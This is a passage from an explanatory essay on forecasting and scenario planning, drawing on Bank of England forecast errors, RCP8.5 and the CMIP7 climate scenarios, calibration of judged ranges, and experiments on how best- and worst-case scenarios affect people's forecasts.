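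Wrong inputs thus account for about 5 of the 8.2 points. The 2 points from export prices feeding through more strongly are a fault in the model, because the error would have occurred even with the right prices. The remainder is the net effect of several influences. For instance, interest rates rose by 5.15 points, rather than the 0.45 markets had expected, which held inflation down.

The estimate for energy may overstate how much of the error the model in use in 2021 would have avoided if staff had given it the actual energy prices. Bank staff made the estimate by running those prices through a newer model, whose treatment of energy they had improved after the episode.

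Inflation then kept exceeding the Bank's two-year-ahead forecasts, by nearly 2 percentage points on average, and wage growth exceeded its forecasts by nearly 3. Wrong input assumptions explain little of this. Energy prices fell faster than the Bank had assumed in several of these forecasts, which should have made inflation lower than forecast. Bank staff mainly suspect that high inflation pushed up wages, which then pushed up prices again, and that their models understated this effect. Their diagnosis is tentative because it rests on a small number of forecasts.

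Assumptions can also fail in the other direction. In August 2022, after gas prices had reached record levels, the Bank assumed in its central forecast that they would stay high, and it predicted a long fall in national output. Prices dropped, and partly for that reason the long fall never came. The committee had also considered a scenario in which gas prices fell, as futures markets expected, and it adopted that assumption for its central forecast in November.

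Two reasonable assumptions can also contradict each other. The Bank takes government spending from announced plans and interest rates from the markets. If traders expect the government to spend more than it has announced, they will expect higher interest rates as well. The forecast then includes the higher rates but not the spending that explains them, so its growth figure is too low.

Forecasters sometimes use assumptions they themselves doubt. In *Central reservations*, Alan Taylor (2026), a member of the committee, argues that market interest rates are a poor guide to the Bank's future decisions because they include a premium that investors demand for bearing risk. He says the recent forecasts assumed interest rates so high that inflation should have ended up below target. To show inflation near 2 per cent, the forecasts had to imply a boost to demand that never arrived, so their errors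 were repeatedly in the same direction. Taylor thought policy was too tight over this period, so he isn't neutral, and he accepts that revised data explain some of the errors. But planners elsewhere can make the same mistake when they use an input they don't believe and then adjust something else until the answer looks right.

None of this makes the Bank an unusually bad forecaster. Its typical error in forecasting inflation a year ahead rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 in 2022–25, but outside forecasters did no better on average over the whole decade. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate relative to common benchmarks. These comparisons are useful for judging forecasters' skill, but they don't help someone who had planned for inflation of 2 or 3 per cent.

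### Forecasting by small changes

The Bank of England's staff have traditionally started each forecast from the previous one and adjusted it for the latest news. Bernanke calls this incrementalism. He accepts that gradual adjustment is usually sensible, but he thinks it can make forecasters slower to notice that the economy has changed. The forecasters also add judgements to correct the models, and if they carry these forward without checking them again, they may not notice that a model isn't working.

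Suppose the factory opens and the town's true demand jumps from 100 to 160 units. An engineer who closes a fifth of the remaining gap at each annual revision will forecast 112, then about 122, then about 129. After three years the forecast is still 31 units too low, even though each change looked prudent. All three forecasts are too low, and errors in the same direction are the best warning that small changes aren't enough.

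If forecasters revise too slowly, one revision should help to predict the next. The Bank of England tested its forecasts from 2015 to 2025 for this pattern. It found predictable revisions for economic growth and unemployment, but no significant evidence of them for wages or for inflation, the variable it cares about most. The growth and unemployment results give some support to the charge that forecasters move too slowly, but they are ambiguous, because a forecaster who overreacts and then backtracks also makes predictable revisions.

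Over the same decade, the Bank's main model without the added judgements would have predicted inflation about as accurately as the published forecasts one year ahead, and slightly more accurately two and three years ahead. But its errors for wages one year ahead would have been almost twice as large as those in the published forecasts. The comparison favours the model, because the Bank used the 2025 version, whose designers had already seen the inflation of 2022.

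The investment economist Michael Grady replied to Bernanke that incrementalism is a useful part of the process. A forecaster who discarded all the old judgements every quarter would have to make new ones, because no model is good enough to use without judgement. That is a fair objection to starting afresh every time, but not to doing so occasionally. The town's engineer could update last year's figure in most years and rebuild it from the reference class every third year, or sooner if several errors in a row have the same sign.

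### Whether to publish a central case at all

Bernanke made twelve recommendations. The first four concern data, software and models, where he found the most serious problems, and others deal with incrementalism, staffing and the order of the reforms. He advised the Bank to keep producing and publishing its central forecast, but to give it less prominence and warn readers when the committee doubts the forecast's assumptions. The committee should also regularly consider alternative scenarios and publish the most useful ones. He would drop the Bank's mean forecasts and its fan charts, which surround the central forecast with widening bands of probability.

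Bernanke argues that a single forecast can't explain a decision, because choosing an interest rate means comparing what would happen under several rates. Likewise, the town council can't tell from a forecast of 100 units how a larger plant would fare. This is a good reason to add scenarios, but not to remove the central case. In April 2026, during an energy shock, the Bank went further than Bernanke had proposed and published three scenarios with no central forecast.

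Many of the arguments about such a step were already in print. In *The Bernanke Review* (2024), Aikman and Barwell had collected 28 short responses from academics, City economists and former Bank officials. Their *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* (2026) later summarised the debate, including disputes over whether the staff should be responsible for the forecast and whether the committee should publish its own path for interest rates. The contributors gave scenarios qualified support. Ben Nabarro of Citi worried that scenarios would make it easier for committee members to avoid the main strategic questions, which is plausible but hard to test.

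Accountability is a stronger reason to keep the central forecast. Chris Giles of the *Financial Times* thought the Bank wanted to disown its forecast because it mistakenly believed that people criticise an institution less when they know less about it. David Aikman argued that outsiders can compare years of fan charts with what happened, but nobody knows how to do that with scenarios. Outsiders could check a scenario if its assumptions came true, but few scenarios' assumptions will. The Bank could calculate its 8.2-point error, and outsiders could check the calculation, only because it had published a number in August 2021. Giles's account of the Bank's motives is guesswork, but the argument for accountability doesn't depend on it.

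In June 2026 Taylor argued that a central forecast exists even when the Bank doesn't publish it. Staff build a scenario by changing the forecast's input data, the model's parameters or both, so they need a baseline to start from. Taylor reconstructed the unpublished baseline for April 2026 from market energy prices and the committee's usual judgement about wages. It fell between the two milder published scenarios.

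Taylor is right about scenarios built in this way, so a faulty baseline spoils all of them. If the town's meters read 10 per cent too high, all three of the engineer's cases will be too high. But it follows only that a set of scenarios needs a reference point, which needn't be the most likely path. Planners can also write scenarios from separate stories, as Shell's did, instead of varying one baseline. It also doesn't follow that anyone should publish the baseline, and Taylor accepts that the Bank may sometimes choose not to. His separate argument for publishing it is that households and firms want to know the most likely path and will take one from markets or commentators if the Bank doesn't supply it. That seems likely, although he offers no measurements.

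Charles Goodhart, a former member of the committee, warned in his 2024 response that readers focus on the middle path and ignore the rest, as they had ignored the bands of the fan chart. He had considered publishing two or four scenarios without a central projection, to make readers think for themselves, but he expected "a howl of rage" that would make this politically impossible. When the Bank did drop its central forecast, the reaction was mostly positive, according to Taylor. This is only weak evidence against Goodhart's prediction, because Taylor is an insider and readers may accept the change more readily in a crisis than in a quiet year.

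Goodhart's warning about the middle path is more troubling, because the Bank published an odd number of scenarios. Taylor's baseline lay below the middle one, so anyone who took that scenario as central would have expected too much inflation. It is not known whether many readers did so. An even number wouldn't fully solve the problem, since readers can average the two middle paths. Whatever the number, the planner can say in the caption which case is central, or that none is.

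## Setting the pessimistic and optimistic cases

The town's engineer has a central figure of 100 units, with provisional optimistic and pessimistic cases of 80 and 160. A councillor may well ask why the pessimistic case is 160 rather than 130 or 200. All three would be bad, so the engineer needs a rule for how far a case should be from the central figure. Planners mostly use a stated percentile, a "reasonable" worst case, a physical or historical bound, or the point at which the plan fails.

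### How far out a case should lie

Percentiles are the most exact way to set the two cases. If the engineer puts the optimistic case at the 10th percentile of demand and the pessimistic case at the 90th, they enclose an 80 per cent range. After enough forecasts, anyone can check whether about eight outcomes in ten fell inside it. The cases can lie at different distances from the centre, as 80 and 160 do, even though demand is as likely to fall below the optimistic case as to rise above the pessimistic one. The 25 per cent weight in the council's table covers all the high-demand futures that the pessimistic case represents. Some of those have demand below 160, so the chance of exceeding 160 can be only 10 per cent.

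The drawback of percentiles is that they require a distribution. Twenty comparable towns would give a rough one, though its 90th percentile would depend on the two or three towns that grew fastest. If no town is comparable, the engineer has to invent a distribution to get a percentile.

The British government uses a looser rule for emergencies. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines a reasonable worst-case scenario as the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes, so that preparations are proportionate as well as effective. Under this rule, a health service would prepare for a pandemic, which it would not do if it planned for the most likely year, but it would not spend without limit to prepare for the worst imaginable disease.

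Officials write the scenario first and judge its likelihood afterwards. According to a description of the method published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), whoever is responsible for each risk should write a "challenging yet plausible" version of it, based on evidence. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) says this scenario is not a prediction of what is most likely. Assessors then estimate its impact and the chance of it occurring within five years. Worst cases can therefore differ widely in probability. The current register's likelihood bands run from below 0.2 per cent to above 25 per cent. Its pandemic scenario, in which up to half the population falls ill, is in the 5 to 25 per cent band, so a reader who takes "worst case" to mean "practically impossible" will be misled.

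The requirement that pessimistic and optimistic cases be "plausible" is hard to apply consistently. *Scenario Best Practices* (Strong, Carpenter and Ralph, 2020) distinguishes "plausible" from "probable", which ranks futures by likelihood, and from "possible", which is a yes-or-no matter. A future is plausible if the argument for it is credible, and the people who write a scenario may judge that differently from the people who use it. The British government has outside experts challenge its scenarios, which helps, but two competent panels could still disagree about which futures are plausible.

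A reasonable worst case has the advantage of remaining valid after an event turns out to be mild. Swine flu in 2009 was milder than the pandemic Britain had planned for, but the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2010) kept the old scenario, noting that the three pandemics of the 20th century had differed in severity. It was right to do so, because a single mild outbreak is weak evidence about how bad the next one could be.

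Bounds are harder to argue with. If the only site for the town's factory has a water main that carries at most 60 units, then the town and factory together could draw at most about 160. Nobody can call a historical bound, such as the driest summer on record, impossible, but the record can be broken. If summers are independent and the climate isn't changing, the chance that at least one of the next ten will be drier than any of the past fifty is 10 in 60, or one in six. The chance is higher if summers are getting drier.

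The last rule starts from the plan and finds the level of demand at which it would fail. Suppose the council builds 100 units and keeps an emergency reserve of 120. Each missing unit costs 3, so the reserve runs out when demand reaches 140. The councillors then need to agree only on whether demand above 140 is credible enough to worry about, not on a whole distribution. This suits disaster planning, where Strong and colleagues use scenarios to test whether a community could cope. The rule is unsuitable for comparing several plans because each fails at its own level of demand. With a plant of 130 units, for example, the same reserve runs out at 170.

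The rules work well together. The engineer could take the 90th percentile from comparable towns, check it against the water main's capacity, and then work out the demand at which each plan would fail. If a plan survives the pessimistic case but would fail if demand were only slightly higher, the council should know that before relying on the result.

### What the optimistic case is for

Planners have an obvious reason to write a pessimistic case. An optimistic case is also useful, though less obviously, because it shows where success would cause trouble. If the council built 160 units and demand was 80, half the plant would stand idle while the town kept repaying the loan.

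The town should check its promises in the same way. Suppose it hopes to reach 80 units by paying a rebate to every household that installs water-saving taps. A budget for 500 rebates may be more than enough in the central case but run out early in the optimistic one, where 3,000 households apply. Likewise, the councillor who wants growth should ask whether the town could house a new factory's workers and supply the water it had promised their employer.

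An optimistic case can also reveal opportunities that need preparation. With 20 units to spare, the town could sell water to its neighbour, but only if a connecting pipe is already in place. To use the optimistic case for these purposes, the council has to build it as carefully as the pessimistic one, because it needs specific figures to decide how many rebates to fund.

### When several drivers go wrong together

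Most outcomes depend on several drivers, and setting every driver to a bad value usually produces a much more extreme case than the planner intended.

A larger town has three districts, each using 40 units on average, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10. If the districts vary independently, their highs and lows partly cancel, as they did for the independent building tasks, so the standard deviation of the town's total is only 10 × √3, or 17.3. The town's 10th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations below its average of 120, or about 98 units. Adding the 10th percentiles of the three districts, about 27.2 units each, gives only about 82. That is 2.2 standard deviations below the town's average, near its 1st percentile.

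In general, if the planner sets each of *n* equal, normally distributed drivers *z* standard deviations from its mean, and every pair has correlation *ρ*, the total lies this many of its own standard deviations from its mean:

*z* × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

| Correlation between the three drivers | Percentile of the total when each driver is at its 10th |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 |
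| 1 (perfect) | 10 |

The same happens at the top, so if the drivers are independent, two cases meant to cover 80 per cent of outcomes cover about 97 per cent. If ten independent drivers are each set at their 10th percentile, the town should expect the actual total to fall below the resulting figure about once in 40,000 tries.

With three independent drivers, a planner can put the total at its 10th percentile by setting each driver at about its 23rd. A Monte Carlo simulation is better when the drivers are unequal or skewed, and the runs near the chosen percentile show which combinations of drivers produce that result. Both methods depend on the correlations between drivers, which are often the hardest numbers to estimate. In a hot summer, people in every district water their gardens at once, so correlations measured in ordinary years may be too low for the pessimistic case.

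The United Nations' population projections show how much the treatment of correlation can move the outer cases. The UN publishes a medium projection and high and low variants, in which women in every country soon have half a child more or half a child fewer than in the medium one. Death rates and migration stay the same. In the 2022 edition, the medium projection for 2100 was 10.4 billion people, the high variant nearly 15 billion and the low variant about 7 billion. The UN also simulates many possible paths of fertility and life expectancy for each country and adds up the countries. In that edition, the simulations gave a 95 per cent range of 8.9 to 12.4 billion, with both variants well outside it.

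Much of the gap comes from correlation between countries. Adding half a child per woman in Nigeria, China and Brazil for most of a century assumes perfect correlation, whereas in the simulations a surprise in one country partly offsets a surprise in another. For the elderly, however, the variants understate the uncertainty. Everyone who will be over 65 in 2060 has already been born, and the variants share the same death rates, so all three give the same number of pensioners. A finance minister who used them as outer cases for pension costs would see no difference between them.

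The variants are still useful for showing how sensitive the total is to fertility, because a difference of half a child per woman is easy to grasp. The probabilistic range is better for setting an outer case, but it assumes that past patterns will continue. The UN's medium figure for 2100 fell from 11.2 billion in the 2017 edition to 10.9 billion, then 10.4 billion, then 10.2 billion in the 2024 edition. Three downward revisions in a row are a reason to doubt the centre of the range as well as its width.

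### Why judged ranges come out too narrow

When there is no model to simulate, someone has to estimate the range, and people tend to make it too narrow. In an early experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained the answers to factual questions. About 20 of the 1,000 ranges should have missed the answer, but 426 did.

Professionals also set their ranges too narrowly. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the American stock market from finance executives over ten years. The market's return fell inside the executives' 80 per cent ranges only 36 per cent of the time. This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because executives surveyed in the same quarter were all forecasting the same return, and the decade included the crash of 2008. But a pessimistic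 case needs a range that allows for crashes.

Several things probably make people's ranges too narrow. People tend to start from their best guess and not move far enough from it. They judge the spread from the few examples that come to mind, which rarely include the extremes. They also like to be informative. Yaniv and Foster found in the 1990s that people often prefer a narrow range that just misses the answer to a very wide one that contains it. An engineer who gives the council a range of 40 to 300 may lose the contract even if that range is well calibrated.

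The way a question is asked affects how wide a range people give. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found that ranges were sometimes only 40 per cent as wide as they should have been, and that asking about each bound separately helped. To get an 80 per cent range for demand this way, the questioner asks for a number that demand has only a one in ten chance of falling below, then separately asks for a number that it has only a one in ten chance of exceeding. A plausible explanation is that the first question prompts people to recall reasons why demand might be low, and the second prompts them to recall reasons why it might be high.

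Another method lets experts choose the confidence level of their ranges. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, asked epidemiologists and ecologists for a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the limits. After adjustment to the 80 per cent level, these ranges contained the truth 68 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for ranges from experts who had to aim for 80 per cent from the start. That is a large improvement from one extra question, but the three studies had only 79 participants in total, and the better ranges were still too narrow. If errors follow a bell curve around the best guess, ranges with 68 per cent coverage would need to be about 1.3 times as wide to reach 80 per cent, and ranges with 52 per cent coverage about 1.8 times as wide.

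A planner can also run what the psychologist Gary Klein calls a premortem, in which the team assumes that the project has already failed and each member writes down why. The engineer might ask colleagues to imagine that it is ten years from now and tankers are driving through the town every day, and to explain how this happened. Someone may mention a second factory, or a leak that nobody budgeted for. The evidence for premortems is less direct. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington reported in 1989 that people explain an event more fully and concretely when they treat it as certain to have happened. Having more reasons should lead people to set wider ranges, but that is an inference, and the engineer shouldn't assume that an hour's premortem has made the ranges wide enough.

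### Checking the width against the record

The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside the stated ranges. If the engineer has given twenty 80 per cent ranges, about sixteen outcomes should lie inside them. A count of twelve strongly suggests that the ranges are too narrow, because a well-calibrated forecaster would get twelve or fewer only about 3 per cent of the time if the forecasts were independent. Five ranges would show very little, because even a well-calibrated forecaster has a 26 per cent chance of missing two or more. It also helps to count misses above and below the ranges separately. If every miss is above the range, the ranges need to move up rather than widen equally in both directions.

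Coverage has a loophole. A forecaster could give absurdly wide ranges eight times out of ten and absurdly narrow ones the other two, and achieve perfect coverage with useless forecasts. The interval score closes it by charging for width as well as for misses. For a range from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome *x* with probability 1 − *α*, the score is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (*l* − *x*) if *x* is below *l*

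(*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (*x* − *u*) if *x* is above *u*

and simply *u* − *l* if the outcome falls inside. Lower is better. For an 80 per cent range *α* is 0.2, so each unit by which the range misses costs 10. Suppose the engineer gave a range of 80 to 160 units, a colleague gave 90 to 130, and demand turned out to be 170.

| 80 per cent range | Width | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 160 | 80 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 180 |
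| 90 to 130 | 40 | 10 × 40 = 400 | 440 |

Both ranges missed the actual demand, but the colleague's missed by much more. Had demand been 120, the colleague's narrower range would have scored 40 against 80, where lower is better, and it scores better for any outcome between 86 and 134. One outcome is therefore weak evidence of who forecasts better, and the town should compare average scores over many forecasts.

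The factor of 2/*α*, here 10, means that forecasters score best by reporting the bounds they believe. Raising the upper bound by one unit always adds 1 to the score, but it also subtracts 10 if the outcome is at least one unit above the old bound. This is worthwhile as long as the chance of such an outcome exceeds one in ten. The forecaster therefore does best by setting the upper bound at the 90th percentile and, by the same reasoning, the lower bound at the 10th.

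### RCP8.5, a high-end case that became the expected one

For outcomes many decades away, nobody will have a record in time to check the width of the range. Climate scientists face this problem, and they can run only a few scenarios through their largest models because each run needs so much computing. They used four for the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. They named each scenario after the extra heating it would cause by 2100, in watts per square metre, and RCP8.5 was the highest.

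The developers of RCP8.5 meant it as a high-end case. According to *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019), it lay around the 90th percentile of published scenarios that had no climate policy. That percentile is a rank among the scenarios researchers had written, not a probability, because researchers don't write scenarios in proportion to how likely they are.

RCP8.5 was also the only one of the four without any climate policy, so people who wanted to know what would happen if governments did nothing had no other scenario to use. Keywan Riahi and colleagues had described it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning one at the high end of many such scenarios. Hundreds of later papers called it simply "business as usual", and Riahi told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer. A study that treats RCP8.5 as the expected future and compares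 it with a low-emission scenario will exaggerate how much damage climate policy prevents.

Critics attacked the scenario itself as well as the label. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, recall that Ritchie and Dowlatabadi asked in 2017 whether the world had enough recoverable coal for it. Coal use would have to grow about fivefold by 2100, partly to make fuel for vehicles once oil ran short. Meanwhile, coal use levelled off and solar power became cheap. Detlef van Vuuren, one of the scenario's developers, told Hausfather in 2019 that emissions that high require a combination such as rapid population growth and heavy coal use, whereas many combinations lead to heating of 6 or 7 watts. The same arithmetic applied to the three districts. Modellers later tried to reach 8.5 watts from five social and economic storylines and succeeded with only one.

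Defenders of RCP8.5 also had serious arguments. A strong warming signal is easier to separate from natural variation, so an extreme scenario is useful for studying how the climate works, whether or not it is likely. Using the same level of heating in successive rounds also lets scientists compare their models. Finally, heating depends on how much carbon stays in the air as well as on how much is emitted. When researchers fed the emissions behind RCP8.5 into models that calculate this, the average heating was about 8.75 watts per square metre, above the scenario's 8.5, so somewhat lower emissions could still produce the heating that the scenario describes.

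*RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) reported that RCP8.5 agreed with total historical emissions to within 1 per cent and was the best match to mid-century under current and stated policies. That is a reasonable case for using it over twenty or thirty years but a weak one for using it to 2100, because scenarios that start from the same past differ little in their early totals and diverge mostly later.

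Experts also disagreed about how likely RCP8.5 was. Hausfather reported a survey in which energy specialists gave it a 5 per cent chance among futures without climate policy, while a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus put the chance of exceeding it by the end of the century at 35 per cent. The two figures estimate slightly different probabilities, but the gap is wide enough to count as deep uncertainty. Both were too low to justify treating the scenario as the expected future.

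### A lower ceiling for the climate scenarios

The newest climate scenarios, which will feed into the next IPCC report, drop this high end. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) judge that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, have become implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the highest scenario of each generation through the same simple climate model.

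| Highest scenario | Warming by 2100, median (°C) | 5th to 95th percentile (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| SRES A1FI (2000) | 4.6 | 3.5–6.1 |
| RCP8.5 (2011) | 4.9 | 3.7–6.5 |
| SSP5-8.5 (late 2010s) | 4.6 | 3.5–6.2 |
| High (2026) | 3.3 | 2.6–4.4 |

The new High scenario has about half the cumulative carbon dioxide emissions of SSP5-8.5. Its designers asked for emissions "as high as plausible", defining plausible as having a likelihood that isn't negligible. In the scenario, governments roll back climate policies, countries stop cooperating and clean technology stagnates. The designers also checked whether there is enough fossil fuel to produce these emissions. Fossil fuel use in the scenario is much higher than the known reserves that companies can extract at today's prices, but much lower than estimates that include undiscovered and currently uneconomic deposits.

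The labels are more careful this time. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that High is not "business as usual", and that Medium, which extends the policies of 2025, isn't the most likely path either. They give no probabilities, because estimating them requires judgements that the field doesn't agree on, but they expect the outermost scenarios to be less likely than those in between. They also leave climate damage out of every scenario so that researchers who add it later don't count it twice. This makes High harder to believe as a whole, because more than 3 degrees of warming has no effect on its economy.

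People disagreed about what the change meant. Donald Trump said the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, called the retirement of the old scenarios "huge news". RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, replied that new scenarios are a routine part of a new round of modelling and that everyone had expected them for years. RealClimate is right about the timetable, but the size of the change is unusual, because the top of the range had hardly moved in three generations and has now fallen by more than a degree. Much of the quarrel could have been avoided if people had presented RCP8.5 as a high-end case all along.

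Climate policy and clean energy also account for only part of the fall. The Medium scenario is about 1.7 degrees cooler than RCP8.5's successor. Hausfather and colleagues compare it with the average of the older scenarios without climate policy, which reached about 3.5 degrees, and attribute roughly 0.7 degrees of the fall to real progress. The other degree is warming that was never likely. They stress that the 0.7 is an estimate, because nobody can know where the world would have gone otherwise. Pielke has since asked in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* whether even the new ceiling is believable.

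Warming could still be high even if the upper limit on emissions is lower, because the climate may be more sensitive than the central estimate. In the High scenario, the 95th percentile of warming in 2100 is 4.4 degrees. Even the Medium scenario has a one in four chance of exceeding 4 degrees by 2150. An engineer designing a sea wall to last that long therefore shouldn't rely only on the median of the High scenario. The scenario's 95th percentile is a suitable stress test, but it is higher than the 95th percentile of warming across all emissions paths, because it combines extreme emissions with an extreme climate response.

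The optimistic end has moved as well. The Very Low scenario allows about 310 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100, compared with about 110 billion in its predecessor, because emissions didn't fall after 2020 as the older scenario had assumed they would. Warming now peaks at about 1.8 degrees before falling back. Van Vuuren and colleagues asked the modellers for realistic cuts up to 2030, so that the scenario would still be achievable when governments used it. According to Hausfather, it would also require the world to remove 655 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air by 2150.

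## What experiments show about giving people best and worst cases

RCP8.5 misled many readers, who mistook a high-end case for the expected one. Researchers have looked for such effects by giving scenarios to some people and not others, then comparing their forecasts. *Why/when can scenarios be harmful for judgmental demand forecasts* (2020), a conference paper, finds only "circumstantial evidence" for the common belief among planners that scenarios help, and some experiments suggest the opposite.

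### Forecasting demand with and without scenarios

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) ran the most direct test in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand*. Sixty-eight business students on a forecasting course at Bilkent University saw graphs of twenty weeks of demand for six phones and tablets. For each product, they forecast the next week's demand, estimated the chance that demand would fall within 5 per cent of their forecast, and chose how many units to produce.

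Twenty-three students had only the graphs. Another 23 also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and 22 read strongly worded versions. In the pessimistic scenario for one phone, a dispute with a supplier threatened to stop production. The researchers had created the demand figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

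| What the students had | Average forecast error (units) | Average chance of meeting a product's demand in full | Expected total sales (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs only | 16.9 | 44.9% | 665 |
| Graphs and mild scenarios | 24.3 | 42.2% | 628 |
| Graphs and strong scenarios | 23.4 | 42.6% | 643 |

Errors were about 40 per cent larger with scenarios than without, and the strength of the wording made no significant difference. Commercial forecasting software had an average error of 10.7 on the same products. The plain average of twenty such weeks should do better still, missing by only about 3 units.

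People who extend a graph by eye give too much weight to its last point, and Goodwin and colleagues think the scenarios made this mistake worse. If demand had just fallen, the pessimistic scenario seemed to fit the graph, so the students apparently believed it and discounted the optimistic one. If demand had just risen, they did the opposite. For example, one phone had sold about 122 units a week on average but only 99 in the last week. The researchers' statistical model implies a forecast of about 99 from students without scenarios and about 92 from students with them. The researchers inferred this explanation from the pattern of errors and did not observe what the students were thinking.

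The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either. The true standard deviation of demand was 12.5 units for three of the products and 25 for the other three. For both kinds of product, the confidence students stated implied a standard deviation of about 5 units without scenarios and between 5 and 6 with them, which is not a significant difference. Reading about a supplier dispute and a successful promotion had little effect on how much variation students expected, and so did seeing a graph with twice the noise.

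The production decisions suffered too. The factory could make a total of 750 units, and dividing them equally among the six products would have given a 50 per cent chance of meeting each product's demand and expected sales of 696 units. Every group averaged lower sales than that, partly because most students left some capacity unused. When the researchers substituted the software's forecasts and used the full capacity, the groups no longer differed significantly, so the harm to the production decisions seems to have come through the students' forecasts. One of the corrected sales averages is slightly above the maximum given in the paper, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

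The students rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness, which is a good reason not to judge a planning method by whether its users found it helpful.

The experiment is seriously limited because its scenarios had no bearing on demand. A real supplier dispute can cut sales, and a forecaster would be wrong to ignore one. The results show that plausible but uninformative scenarios can do harm, but they don't show that informative ones would. The scenarios were also single paragraphs, written by someone else, about one week ahead. The result is most relevant to a sales manager's routine forecasts and much less so to a council choosing a plant for the next ten years.

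### Seeing the opposite case

In a companion study, *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting when assessing the implications* (2019), Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues asked people to assume that a best or worst case had come true and then forecast product demand or a stock market index. Some had read only that scenario, while others had also read its opposite. In two experiments, people who had read both gave higher forecasts for the best case and lower ones for the worst case, and were more confident in their forecasts. Reading one scenario shouldn't change what people expect under the other, because the two describe different futures.

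An engineer who writes both cases in one afternoon might therefore choose 70 and 175 units, while two engineers working separately would have chosen 80 and 160. The wider range could be an improvement, since people's ranges are usually too narrow. But the extra width comes from contrasting the two cases rather than from evidence about demand, so the range could equally be too wide.

A committee may not cancel such effects. Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin (2020), in *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use*, gave 118 people a statistical forecast for each of 18 products, with either an optimistic or a pessimistic scenario. They then paired each person who had read the optimistic scenarios with one who had read the pessimistic ones, and asked each of the 59 pairs to agree on a forecast. Unlike in the experiment with the 68 students, the individual forecasts varied with both the direction of the scenario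 and the strength of its wording. The pairs' forecasts depended on how strongly worded the two scenarios were in combination. The researchers mainly measured how far people moved from the statistical forecast, so the results don't show whether discussion made the pairs' forecasts more accurate.

### Predicting when a task will be finished

Unlike the participants in those experiments, the students studied by Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) had a personal stake in the outcome, because they were predicting when they would finish their own work. In the four experiments in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios While Predicting Task Completion Times*, the students wrote scenarios, predicted when they would actually finish, and later reported when they had.

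| Experiment | Task | Predicted finish (days before deadline) | Actual finish (days before deadline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | School assignment | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 2 | School assignment | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | School assignment | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | Tax return | 15.5 | 12.1 |

In the first experiment, 78 students each wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario. The realistic scenarios were much like the best cases. They included half a problem on average, while the worst cases included nearly six. Students who wrote a worst case said they would finish after the deadline if it came true, but their actual predictions were no later than the other students'. One in five students missed the deadline, though none had predicted it.

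The students had rated the worst cases as implausible, so in the second experiment the researchers instead asked 107 students to write a scenario, then a different one, then a third. The later scenarios contained more problems, but only the first was clearly related to the final prediction, even though the date implied by the third was almost exactly right on average.

The gloomier scenarios may have had no influence because they came last. The third experiment tested this by having some students write the worst case first and others the best case first, while a control group wrote nothing. All three groups made similar predictions, which were too optimistic. In the best cases, students finished three days early, and in the worst cases, less than half a day early. The average student actually finished 0.7 days early.

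In the fourth experiment, researchers asked 98 students to write either an optimistic or a pessimistic scenario about finishing their tax returns, and to make it plausible or implausible. Students who wrote a plausible optimistic scenario predicted finishing 19 days early, compared with 12 for an implausible one. Plausibility made no significant difference for pessimistic scenarios (14 days early for plausible ones and 16 for implausible ones), even though the students themselves found the plausible setbacks credible.

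In the fifth experiment, another student read each of those scenarios and predicted when its writer would finish. These readers predicted a finish 22 days before the deadline after an optimistic scenario and 6 days before it after a pessimistic one. They gave the scenarios too much weight, because the writers of the two kinds of scenario finished at about the same time.

Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that people are motivated to dismiss pessimistic scenarios about their own projects. This is plausible, but the outsiders also knew less about the task and were reading a scenario instead of writing one. Only 54 of the 98 taxpayers later said when they had finished. Each task was small, had a deadline and belonged to one student, so a project team that answers to a client may behave differently. Still, a manager who asks the team to "think about the worst case" and then asks for a completion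 date shouldn't assume that the exercise has affected the date.

An earlier experiment by Roger Buehler and colleagues had more success in making predictions less biased. They asked people to recall when they usually finished such tasks and to write a scenario in which they finished this one at the usual time. It isn't clear whether the scenario or the recollection reduced the bias, but the recollection is a small version of the outside view, which has better support.

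### Reading scenarios and writing them

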